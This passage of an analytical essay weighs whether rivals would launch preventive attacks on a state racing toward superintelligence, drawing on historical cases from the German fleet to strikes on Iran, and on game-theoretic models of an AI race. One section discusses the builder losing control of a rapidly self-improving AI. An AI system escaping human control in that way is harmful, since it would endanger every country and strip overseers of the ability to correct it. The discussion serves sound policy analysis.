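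Iraq supports the rest of Drexler's argument much less strongly. The United States was vastly stronger than Iraq, which could not retaliate against American cities, and American leaders had other motives for removing Saddam. Soviet leaders would have had to accept a far greater risk to attack the democracies, on equally doubtful evidence.

### Technologies that leaders dismiss

Analysts and leaders can also doubt a program that is real. In 1943 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted that Germany was building a long-range rocket, partly because he assumed it would need an impractically large charge of solid fuel. The V-2 used liquid fuel, and the first ones hit London in September 1944. Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief, at first suspected that his spies' reports on the atomic bomb were disinformation meant to lure the Soviet Union into wasting money.

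People who dismiss a technology in effect start from the top row of the table, at half a percent. The clues that would raise a suspicious analyst's estimate from 10 percent to 57 percent would raise theirs to only about 6 percent.

Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it, which may make preventive war less likely. It is also hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over a rival's ostensibly harmless computing. But the builder can't rely on a rival's disbelief for safety. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if the builder's leading AI systems were evidently improving themselves rapidly. A government that had ignored the program until then would have to judge it in a hurry, with no shared understanding of what the builder intended.

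An analyst who does take the technology seriously will have trouble measuring it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted the way planes or missiles can, and that existing assessments of its capabilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could study the same program and disagree about how it affected the balance of power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that governments might also act on rumors of a breakthrough.

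### How Chinese analysts read American AI

Chinese military writing offers direct evidence of how a rival interprets an AI program. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in a match broadcast live. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, had built the program. For *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), Xiao assembled more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and estimated what would have happened without AlphaGo by combining comparable cases that it did not affect. Xiao found that AlphaGo's release led to a significant increase in the Chinese military's publications on military AI.

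Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American power. Xiao, quoted by Patell and Guest, writes that they "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities". The program was neither secret nor military, and its builders worked in Britain, so both clues in the worked estimate were missing. A builder therefore can't assume that civilian ownership will reassure a rival. Patell and Guest note that the assumption of close ties between company and state may be wrong, but it has some basis, since in 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million.

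Xiao's count measures attention rather than fear. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* better conveys the mood. It examines 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 with "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Interest was minimal until 2015, when writers began responding to the Third Offset strategy, an American plan to keep a military lead through new technology. American success then became a major source of anxiety. Hu Xiaofeng, a war-gaming specialist at China's National Defense University, argued in 2016 that a country could gradually catch up in mechanized forces or computer networks but might never catch up in military AI, because war might not leave it time.

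This is close to Drexler's claim about a fatal lag, and it came from an influential officer on the rival's side. But the articles mostly recommend imitation. China published its own national AI plan in July 2017, and some foreign analysts have noted that it closely resembles American documents from the year before. The sample also overrepresents enthusiasts, since people who write about military AI tend to think it important. Two of the Chinese writers, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could harm the armed forces.

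Hu returned to the subject in January 2025 in the Chinese military's official newspaper. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu (2025) write that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across most tasks, would favor the attacker so strongly that the best defense would be to strike first. They also warn that inexperience with AGI makes it easy to overestimate an adversary, and they end by urging readers to guard against an enemy's surprise attack with it. An officer who accepted all of this would have a reason to act on his fears even though he knew they might be exaggerated.

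The article is a contribution to a newspaper forum, not a statement of policy. Its English translator notes that Chinese military writers did not visibly follow up on it and turned to more practical uses of AI. Most Western specialists doubt that the Chinese government prioritizes AGI. They disagree with those who think it does partly because the usual Chinese term can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or merely "general-purpose AI". A foreign analyst looking for a race to AGI can therefore mistake a policy document about putting chatbots into factories for evidence of one.

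American assessments of China have been no steadier. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that set off talk of a "Sputnik moment" and a sharp fall in American technology stocks. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), later analysis suggested that simply extrapolating existing trends could have predicted the model's performance. Many American politicians and commentators have said China is winning the AI race, while Chinese military writers of the same period mostly thought their country was behind and had to catch up.

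## What rivals have done in the past

Governments have often feared a rival's growing strength but have usually tolerated it. In 1914 and 1941, however, great powers went to war partly because they expected to be too weak to win later. States have also raided each other's nuclear programs, though the target could rarely do much in return.

### Britain and the German fleet

In 1898 and 1900 Germany passed laws to build a battle fleet against Britain, which had the world's largest navy. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the program, wanted two large German warships for every three British ones. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, explains that this ratio would have given Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. Tirpitz hoped it would also force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power. A memo reprinted in German History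 in Documents and Images' *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900) shows that his office had concluded Germany could not strike at Britain's overseas trade. The fleet therefore had to be large enough to make the Royal Navy afraid of a battle.

For some years the German fleet would be big enough to alarm Britain but too small to defend itself. Tirpitz expected that Germany would have to pass through this "danger zone" before it was safe. The Germans had in mind the precedent of 1807, when the British bombarded Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, and took the Danish fleet so that Napoleon could not use it.

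British officials gave Germany reason to worry. Admiral John Fisher, who became head of the Royal Navy in October 1904, proposed seizing the German fleet at its base in Kiel. King Edward VII reportedly told him he must be mad. Newspapers with ties to Fisher called for a similar attack. In February 1905, Arthur Lee, a junior navy minister, said that the navy would strike before the other side had time to read that a war was on.

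Dunley (2015) argues in *Sir John Fisher and the policy of strategic deterrence, 1904-1908* that Fisher was probably bluffing. He found no sign in the Admiralty's records of even a cursory study of such an attack, and he argues that Fisher spread the idea to convince Berlin that a war would go badly for Germany. The Germans took the threat seriously. Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered quiet preparations for a British attack in the spring, sought an alliance with Russia, and overruled his army's chief of staff to set aside troops for seizing neutral Denmark. Drexler's paragraph leaves out the danger that a builder afraid of a preventive attack may become more aggressive.

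In *England and the German Fleet*, part of his memoirs, Tirpitz (1920) claimed that in 1904 and 1905 Britain was strongly inclined to destroy Germany's position with a single blow, and would have run no risk in doing so. He resisted pressure to build much faster, and offered to resign over it in early 1906, because he thought larger demands would probably bring a direct threat of war and no immediate benefit. He was defending his life's work after a lost war, and he admitted that the navy couldn't have absorbed more ships anyway. Still, a country might well slow its buildup while it is most exposed to attack. Tirpitz did not stay cautious for long, and a 1908 law raised the building rate to four large ships a year.

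Britain never launched a preemptive attack on the German fleet. Until well after 1906, its naval policy focused more on France and Russia than on Germany. When Britain turned its attention to Germany, it built more ships, which was cheaper than going to war. The government raised taxes to pay for them, and Britain entered the war in 1914 with 45 modern battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction, against Germany's 26. Germany had planned a fleet 67 percent the size of Britain's but reached 58 percent. Bönker writes that clear-headed observers in both countries saw almost immediately who would win the race.

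A battleship took two or three years to build, in a yard that foreign naval attachés could often visit. Many people in Britain still suspected Germany in 1909 of secretly building faster. But Britain was richer and could respond to each German increase before it mattered, so *t* in the worked example stayed close to zero. A rival that could see the builder's progress and match it would have little reason to attack. Drexler expected replicators to advance too fast for a rival to keep up this way.

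### Germany in 1914

Germany soon began to worry about a build-up on its own eastern border. Russia had recovered from its defeat by Japan in 1905, and in the summer of 1914 it adopted a "Great Program" to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 percent by 1917. French loans were paying for railways that would carry Russian troops west more quickly. The German war plan relied on beating France in about six weeks, before Russia was ready, and faster Russian mobilization would eventually make it unworkable.

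In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told his Austrian counterpart that any further delay would reduce their chances. A few weeks later he told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years, and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war. The historian Niall Ferguson quotes both conversations in *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, an extract published by Schools History. German leaders had repeatedly rejected the idea, but in Ferguson's account Moltke won over the kaiser and the civilian politicians that summer. After a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne in June, Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia at the risk of war with Russia, and it declared war on Russia on August 1.

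Historians disagree about how much Germany's fear that Russia would be too strong by 1917 explains the outbreak of war. The history *The First World War* contrasts Moltke's eagerness for an early war with the attitude of Germany's political leaders. Trachtenberg accepts the standard view that Germany fought a preventive war. But an H-Diplo review notes that he found many parallels in the thinking of Russian and French leaders, which makes the motive a weaker explanation of why Germany in particular took the risk. An article in Military Strategy Magazine questions whether fear of falling behind drove the arms race at all, and attributes it to the great powers' habit of using armed threats to outmaneuver one another.

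The best reason for caution is Germany's decision not to attack in the winter of 1905–06. Russia had just lost a war and was in the middle of a revolution, France had no other strong ally on the continent, and some German leaders saw a perfect opportunity for war. The kaiser and his chancellor refused, partly because the navy was too weak to face Britain. A government that cared mainly about fighting before its rivals grew stronger would have fought then. By 1914 the prospect of a stronger Russia seems to have made German leaders much more willing to gamble, but the crisis itself had begun for other reasons. Britain had won the naval race peacefully, and Bönker adds that the defeat fed German leaders' panic about losing their country's place as a world power.

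### Japan in 1941

In July 1940, a month after France surrendered to Germany, the US Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which authorized expanding the American fleet by about 70 percent. Japanese naval planners had long believed that they needed a fleet about 70 percent as large as the American one to have a chance in a defensive war. They expected to have slightly more than that at the end of 1941, but expected the ratio to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944 as the new American ships entered service.

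The United States shortened Japan's deadline. When Japan occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets, which soon cut off Japan's supply of American oil. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its navy had enough in storage for roughly two years, or less if it had to fight.

Japan's leaders knew the odds were poor. On November 1 the navy minister, Shigetaro Shimada, told his colleagues that the navy had a very good chance in the opening campaign, but that in a third year of war, shortages of materials and the weakness of Japanese industry would begin to have an effect. *Japanese Strategy in the First Phase of the Pacific War*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, concludes that nobody could have drawn up a reasonable plan, because war with the United States and Britain was "preposterous" for a country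 of Japan's strength. But the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, feared that Japan would become a third-class nation within a few years if it did nothing.

On December 7 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and, at almost the same time, British and American territories in Asia. It could not reach the shipyards building the new ships. Its leaders hoped to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, fortify a ring of islands and hold out until the Americans grew tired of fighting.

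This case fits Drexler's conclusion better than any other. Japan attacked a far richer country while it still could, expecting to lose a long war. Historians generally accept that the projected fleet ratios and the shrinking oil supply determined the timing of the attack, but fewer would say that they explain the war. Japan had been trying to conquer China since 1937, and the American conditions for supplying oil included leaving China. A deal was possible, but the Japanese army refused to consider it, so the commitment problem was only part of the cause.

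American officials meant the oil embargo to restrain Japan, but it gave Japan a second reason to fight soon. A state that tries to weaken its rival while racing to build a strategic technology may likewise provoke an earlier attack.

### How common such wars are

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted three preemptive wars among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. They were the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Reiter thought that leaders often hold back from striking first because they don't want the blame for starting a war. In October 1973, for example, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, refused to strike first against Egypt and Syria for fear of losing American support.

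Reiter's result is reassuring about Drexler's two gunmen, who each fear an immediate shot. But it is little evidence about attacks by declining states on rising ones, because he did not count preventive wars. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, tried to count both kinds together. From standard databases of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, he picked out those that a state satisfied with the existing order had started against one that wanted to change it, reasoning that a satisfied state has little reason to start a war except to head off a threat. His best estimate is that 29 percent of the wars, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive, with a range from 19 to 33 percent depending on the coding rules.

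Lindley also compared the two sides' power, measured by population, industry, energy use and military size. States that started preemptive or preventive wars had on average less than half the power of the states they attacked, while states that started wars to change the existing order usually had at least twice their victims' power. He took the weaker states' decision to attack as a sign of desperation. If so, a rival may attack even when it is much weaker, as Japan did.

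His method is rough. The databases do not record whether a threat was immediate, so he could not separate preemption from prevention. The rule also depends on judging which states were satisfied, and it would miss a country that both wanted conquests and feared decline, as Germany did in 1914 and Japan did in 1941.

Neither study can show how likely a shift in power is to lead to war, because both start from wars that happened. They therefore leave out peaceful shifts, such as when the United States overtook Britain as the world's largest industrial power in the late nineteenth century and the two became allies.

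### Raids on nuclear programs

Attacks on nuclear programs are closer to Drexler's subject, because the attacker wants to stop a technology before it works. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 when a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had started for other reasons.

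The earliest target was a plant in German-occupied Norway that produced heavy water, which the German nuclear program needed for its reactor experiments. A British commando raid failed in November 1942. Norwegian saboteurs trained in Britain wrecked the equipment in February 1943, but the Germans repaired it within months. Allied bombers attacked in November 1943 and set the plant back a few more months. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. The Allies needed four attempts to deal with this one plant, and the German program was nowhere near producing a bomb.

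Iran and Israel each attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor, which both saw as a threat. Iranian jets damaged it slightly in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, and Israel destroyed it in June 1981. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it was subject to international inspection. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterward that Saddam Hussein would have produced several bombs and that there would have been "another Holocaust". Iraq, which was occupied with its war against Iran, did not retaliate.

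The raid did Israel little harm, but scholars doubt how much it achieved. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that before 1981 Iraq was drifting toward a weapons option without a firm commitment, and that the attack persuaded Saddam to start a determined secret effort to build nuclear weapons. American aircraft bombed Iraqi nuclear sites again during the 1991 Gulf War and missed some facilities because the United States did not know they existed.

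In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that North Korea had helped build in the Syrian desert. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to do it. Bush thought the mission would be militarily easy but worried about bombing a sovereign country without warning. Israel said nothing publicly about the raid. Syria denied that it had lost a reactor, bulldozed the site and did not respond with force. Unlike Iraq, it never rebuilt. As at Osirak, the program depended on one building, the attack came before the reactor was running, and the country attacked was in no position to fight back.

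### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran was a much harder target. Fuhrmann, writing more than a decade before the attacks, listed about six Iranian sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy, and noted that Iran could retaliate by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Israel and the United States discussed an attack for years without launching one.

Israel and the United States held back from bombing Iran's nuclear sites until June 2025. On June 13 Israel began bombing nuclear sites, air defenses and missile launchers, and it killed several leading nuclear scientists. On June 22 American bombers dropped 14 of the country's largest conventional bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Three months earlier, American intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.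 Israel thought Iran was closer to having one. It also had a good opportunity to attack, because in the previous year it had badly damaged Iran's air defenses and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that was Iran's main ally.

Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and launched a limited attack on an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on June 24. About a thousand people died in Iran.

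Officials disagreed about what the bombing had accomplished. President Trump said the enrichment sites had been obliterated. A preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay to Iran's program at a few months, and the Pentagon later said it was closer to two years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the bombing, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. The bombing destroyed a great deal of equipment, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was, and the attackers lost much of their ability to track what remained.

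On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, on a much larger scale, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped. The war's aims went well beyond the nuclear program, so it is an imperfect test of Drexler's argument. But two attacks in less than a year support Bas and Coe's warning that limited strikes may need repeating. They also show that states will sometimes attack a country that can hurt them badly, provided it has no nuclear weapons.

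### Attacks that states considered and dropped

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. His administration's options included dropping tactical nuclear weapons on Chinese facilities and sending saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action or at least Soviet acceptance of an American attack, but Khrushchev was not interested.

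William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) to reconstruct the American debate over attacking China's nuclear program. In 1964 a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, argued that a small Chinese nuclear force would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of a strike. That September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later, using enriched uranium. American analysts had expected plutonium and concentrated on the wrong plant, so a strike might well have missed the one that made the bomb's fuel.

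Five years later the Soviet Union also considered attacking China's nuclear sites. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb. After soldiers from the two countries fought over an island on their border in March 1969, Soviet officials began hinting at an attack. In August a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to one, and the Americans made it clear that they were opposed. China had only a few weapons that could reach Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union had thousands. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing that October and to agree to border talks. Fuhrmann thinks that the Soviet Union seriously considered the strike. Others suspect that, like Fisher, it mainly wanted to frighten its rival.

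India came close to attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s. Indira Gandhi approved a plan and then called it off at the last minute, partly because officials expected international condemnation. Pakistan was also considering attacks on Indian nuclear sites. In 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. In 1994 US Secretary of Defense William Perry was "prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's nuclear program, even though a war would have put Seoul under North Korean artillery fire. A diplomatic agreement ended that crisis, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

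The table sorts the main cases by how the target could have retaliated. It leaves out raids during ongoing wars, except for Iraq's missile attack on Israel's Dimona reactor.

| Target's ability to retaliate | Attacked | Considered, then dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | Iraq (1981, 1993, 1998), Syria (2007) | South Africa (1970s, by the Soviet Union) |
| Serious, but without a usable nuclear arsenal | Iran (2025, 2026) | China (1963–64), Pakistan (1980s), North Korea (1994) |
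| Nuclear | Israel (1991, Iraqi missiles missed Dimona) | Soviet Union (early 1950s), China (1969), Israel (after 1981, by Libya) |

Several governments have planned or discussed, in some detail, a preventive strike on a country that might already have nuclear weapons. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whom Fuhrmann quotes, found such a strike hard to imagine. Only Iraq carried one out, when it was already losing a war, and its missiles landed nowhere near the reactor. Drexler's builder would belong in the bottom row of the table.

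### What made attacks more likely

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it, and used statistics to test several explanations. A state was more likely to do either if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies conflicted.

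The coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figure, which rules out a computational error but not a mistake in choosing the cases.

Fuhrmann and Kreps saw no sign that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred states from attacking. Governments accepted substantial consequences when they thought a particular country's bomb would be a serious threat to them. Of the study's findings, this bears most directly on Drexler because it supports his fourth premise, that the rival may find the consequences of attacking bearable.

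But this is hard to reconcile with the individual cases. Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States decided against attacking China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and India's officials worried about condemnation. A government that plans a raid and cancels it for fear of retaliation still counts as having seriously considered an attack, so counting such plans may hide some of the deterrent effect. The data also show little about the effect of a large nuclear arsenal, because so few of the targets had one.

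Drexler's builder was a group of democracies, but that may protect it less than the historical record suggests. According to Fuhrmann, every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a country that was not a democracy, although Australia, Britain, France and India all built the bomb or considered it. He suggests that other governments find democracies less threatening because their institutions restrain them. Alliances probably explain much of the pattern, though, since bombing a British or French reactor in the 1950s would have risked war with the United States. Many Soviet officials also apparently doubted Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, so American democracy probably did little to reassure them.

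### Why past restraint may not carry over

There are very few recorded cases in which a state could have attacked a nuclear-armed rival's program in peacetime. Even if there were ten independent cases and no attack in any of them, that would be consistent with a true rate of attack as high as 26 percent per case. With only four such cases, the upper limit would be 53 percent. The cases also aren't really independent, because the same few governments recur.

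The bigger problem is that a first atomic bomb was never a decisive advantage over a great power. A Chinese bomb would make China harder to invade or coerce, but it would not let China disarm the United States. Robert Johnson's advice in 1964 depended on that judgment. The Soviet bomb likewise ended the American monopoly without leaving the United States defenseless. In the worked example's terms, the rival's war value would have fallen somewhat instead of collapsing to nearly nothing, and the theory predicts restraint in such cases. States that did foresee a collapse sometimes attacked, as Israel did when Begin thought a single reactor might lead to Israel's destruction, and as Japan did when Tojo expected it to become a third-rate power.

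Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a reason to doubt that nuclear-armed states would always hold back. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the sites before they were ready. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and prepared an air strike and an invasion in case it failed. He later put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Yet the missiles would not have let the Soviet Union disarm the United States, which had far more warheads.

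If a government would run that risk over a modest change in the balance, it might run a greater one to avoid being at a rival's mercy. In the bargain that ended the crisis, the Soviet Union removed the missiles, and the United States promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. American aircraft could verify the removal by photographing the sites being dismantled and the ships carrying the missiles home. A builder that had learned to make an assembler could not prove that it had given up the ability, because it could dismantle its laboratories and still keep the knowledge.

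## The dispute over a national superintelligence program

In 2024 several influential Americans called for an effort much like the one Drexler had warned against. They wanted the United States, alone or with its allies, to beat China to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They thought losing this race would be more dangerous than taking part in it. Many of their critics accept their description of the technology but draw the opposite conclusion.

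### The case for a national effort

Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, expected AI to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and then to improve very quickly. He argued in *Situational Awareness* that private companies could not manage this alone because their security was so weak that China could copy their models and methods. The United States would then have paid for the research without gaining a lead. He expected the government to take over the work in 2027 or 2028, and he thought it should.

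He wanted a large lead mainly for safety. With a two-year lead, a country could stop for six months to check that it controlled its systems and still finish first, but a lead of only two months would force it to rush through the most dangerous stage of development. He doubted that a treaty would work as well as a large lead, because if two countries both halted, whichever secretly resumed could pull ahead within months. He thought that once the United States was clearly winning, though, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for ending the race.

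Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The coalition would secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from adversaries and build powerful AI quickly. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (a phrase that Katzke and Futerman quote) and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Its adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same offer than competing.

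In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It also wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI and data center companies and to give their supplies the highest defense priority.

If someone is going to build the technology soon, and the first to build it will be able to dominate everyone else, American restraint would affect only who builds it first. This argument for a national program does not require the United States to be especially virtuous. Drexler accepted much of it, and he rejected local suppression for the same reason.

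The weakest point in the case for a national program is the claim that China will build superintelligence anyway. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes China's approach as messy and still developing. AGI is moving up the government's list of priorities, but it is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley and may never become one. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence.

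An American crash program might convince Chinese leaders that superintelligence is urgent, as Hiroshima convinced Stalin that the atomic bomb was. Advocates of the program could answer that China will reach that conclusion sooner or later, so the United States should use the time it has. That is reasonable, but it makes the program a gamble on finishing before China reacts.

### What the US government has done since

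The United States has not set up the program the commission proposed. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 stressed American leadership and called for faster construction of data centers and stricter enforcement of export controls, but it did not put the government in charge of building AGI. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy combines its supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research with AI. The executive order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but its goal was scientific discovery, not superintelligence. The defense act that Trump signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to study AGI.

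The government has also tried to slow China down. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) points out that successive administrations have restricted exports of advanced chips and investment in Chinese technology. But Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, which CNAS says improved the prospects for AI diplomacy.

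As of late 2026, private companies run the leading American projects, with the government's encouragement and some of its money. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that several "AI Manhattan Projects" already exist in corporate form. A Chinese analyst might well agree, especially since the Department of Energy itself called AI "the next Manhattan Project" in 2025. The American effort is less than the all-out, secret, military program that Drexler had in mind, but it already combines a race for a possibly decisive technology with an attempt to hold a rival back, as American policy toward Japan did in 1941.

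### Whether a race can be safe from attack

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the advocates' assumptions that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive advantage and that states are well informed and care above all about their survival. They argue that racing then risks war unless rivals don't grasp the stakes, don't know about the project or think they can win the race, and that each of these conditions undermines the reason for racing.

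If Chinese leaders don't grasp the stakes, they aren't racing, and the United States has no need to hurry. To hide the project, the builder has to guard against spies as well as satellites. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma, because a builder with weak security will lose its lead to theft, but strong security takes away the rival's best peaceful way of catching up. Strong security also tends to concentrate the work in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

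The last condition is the most awkward for the program's advocates. A rival that thinks it can win has a reason to wait rather than attack, but it will think so only if the race is close. In a close race, the builder can't stop for six months to check its systems without risking its lead. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead big enough to allow time for safety work, but a lead that big would frighten China.

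Katzke and Futerman recognize that attacking the United States could be suicidal. But they suggest that a rival might expect a limited attack on data centers and chip factories, by hacking or with conventional weapons, to lead only to a limited war, and might prefer that risk to permanent subjection. History offers little support for this, since Iraq's missile attack on Dimona is the only known strike of this kind on a country with nuclear weapons. Their argument shows that a well-informed rival would be tempted to attack, but it doesn't show that an attack is likely.

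In their view, Amodei increased the temptation to attack first by writing of an "eternal 1991", meaning a lasting period of democratic strength like the one at the end of the Cold War. To the governments in Moscow and Beijing, 1991 is the year the Soviet state collapsed. As the worked example showed, a builder's ability to retaliate does far less to deter a rival that expects to be destroyed.

### Losing control of the winning system

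A rival might also fear that the builder would lose control of its own AI. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but Katzke and Futerman argue that it is more likely in the same circumstances that would make superintelligence decisive. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up, so a decisive lead probably requires very fast improvement, perhaps with AI systems designing their successors. Safety methods that worked on one generation might then fail on the next, with no time to find new ones. A race makes this worse by moving researchers and computing power from safety work to faster development.

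Drexler's paragraph does not consider this danger, which could raise *t* above the threshold for war. In the earlier calculation, a rival gave each of three steps a 75 percent chance, the last being that the builder would use its advantage to threaten the rival's survival. This put *t* at 42 percent, just under the threshold. If there is also a 20 percent chance that a builder with good intentions would lose control of the system, with results as bad for the rival as an attack, the probability for the last step, counting this risk, rises to 80 percent and *t* rises to 45 percent, just over the threshold. The rival would still have reason to fear a loss of control even if it fully trusted the builder's intentions.

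Katzke and Futerman illustrate how a government might still decide to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Suppose it also considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cared only about national survival would then race.

But the example leaves out war. If racing could also provoke a war that the government considered equally bad, the answer would change once the chance of that war passed about 11 percent. The advocates and their critics therefore disagree partly about how likely racing is to provoke a war, a probability that neither side can measure.

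A successful project could also threaten democracy at home, because the few people who controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. Foreign governments would have reason to care too. If democracies seem less threatening because their institutions restrain their leaders, a system that freed a few officials from those restraints would remove some of that reassurance.

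### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

Some advocates admit that a race is dangerous but think it unavoidable, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the choice is really a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They use these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
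| Builder holds back | Each gets 10 | Builder gets 0, rival gets 2 |
| Builder races | Builder gets 2, rival gets 0 | Each gets 1 |

Two outcomes are stable. If both sides hold back, neither gains by racing, because it would get 2 instead of 10. If both race, neither gains by stopping alone, because it would get 0 instead of 1. The problem is how to move from both racing to both holding back.

Suppose the builder thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the builder, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so the builder should hold back if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states could cooperate even if they could only imperfectly verify each other's restraint.

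That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's table, where a state that holds back alone ends up only slightly worse off than in a mutual race. The advocates fear that such a state would end up at its rival's mercy, which Katzke and Futerman themselves treat as a worst case elsewhere. If the payoff for holding back alone were −20 instead of 0, the builder would need to be 72 percent sure that its rival would hold back. If the payoff for a mutual race were also lowered, to −15, because the race might end in war or loss of control, the threshold would fall to 38 percent. The required trust depends on how much worse it is to hold back alone than for both sides to race.

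Abraham and colleagues, at the research organization RAND, built a model that can produce either kind of dilemma. Two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers. The chance that a country keeping the normal pace beats one that accelerates is *x*. When the other country keeps the normal pace, accelerating pays if

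(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country expects to gain from a better chance of coming first. If, for example, *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 24. The table gives the payoffs for a cost below 24 and for one above it.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 74 for that country, 26 for the other | 44 for that country, −4 for the other |
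| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

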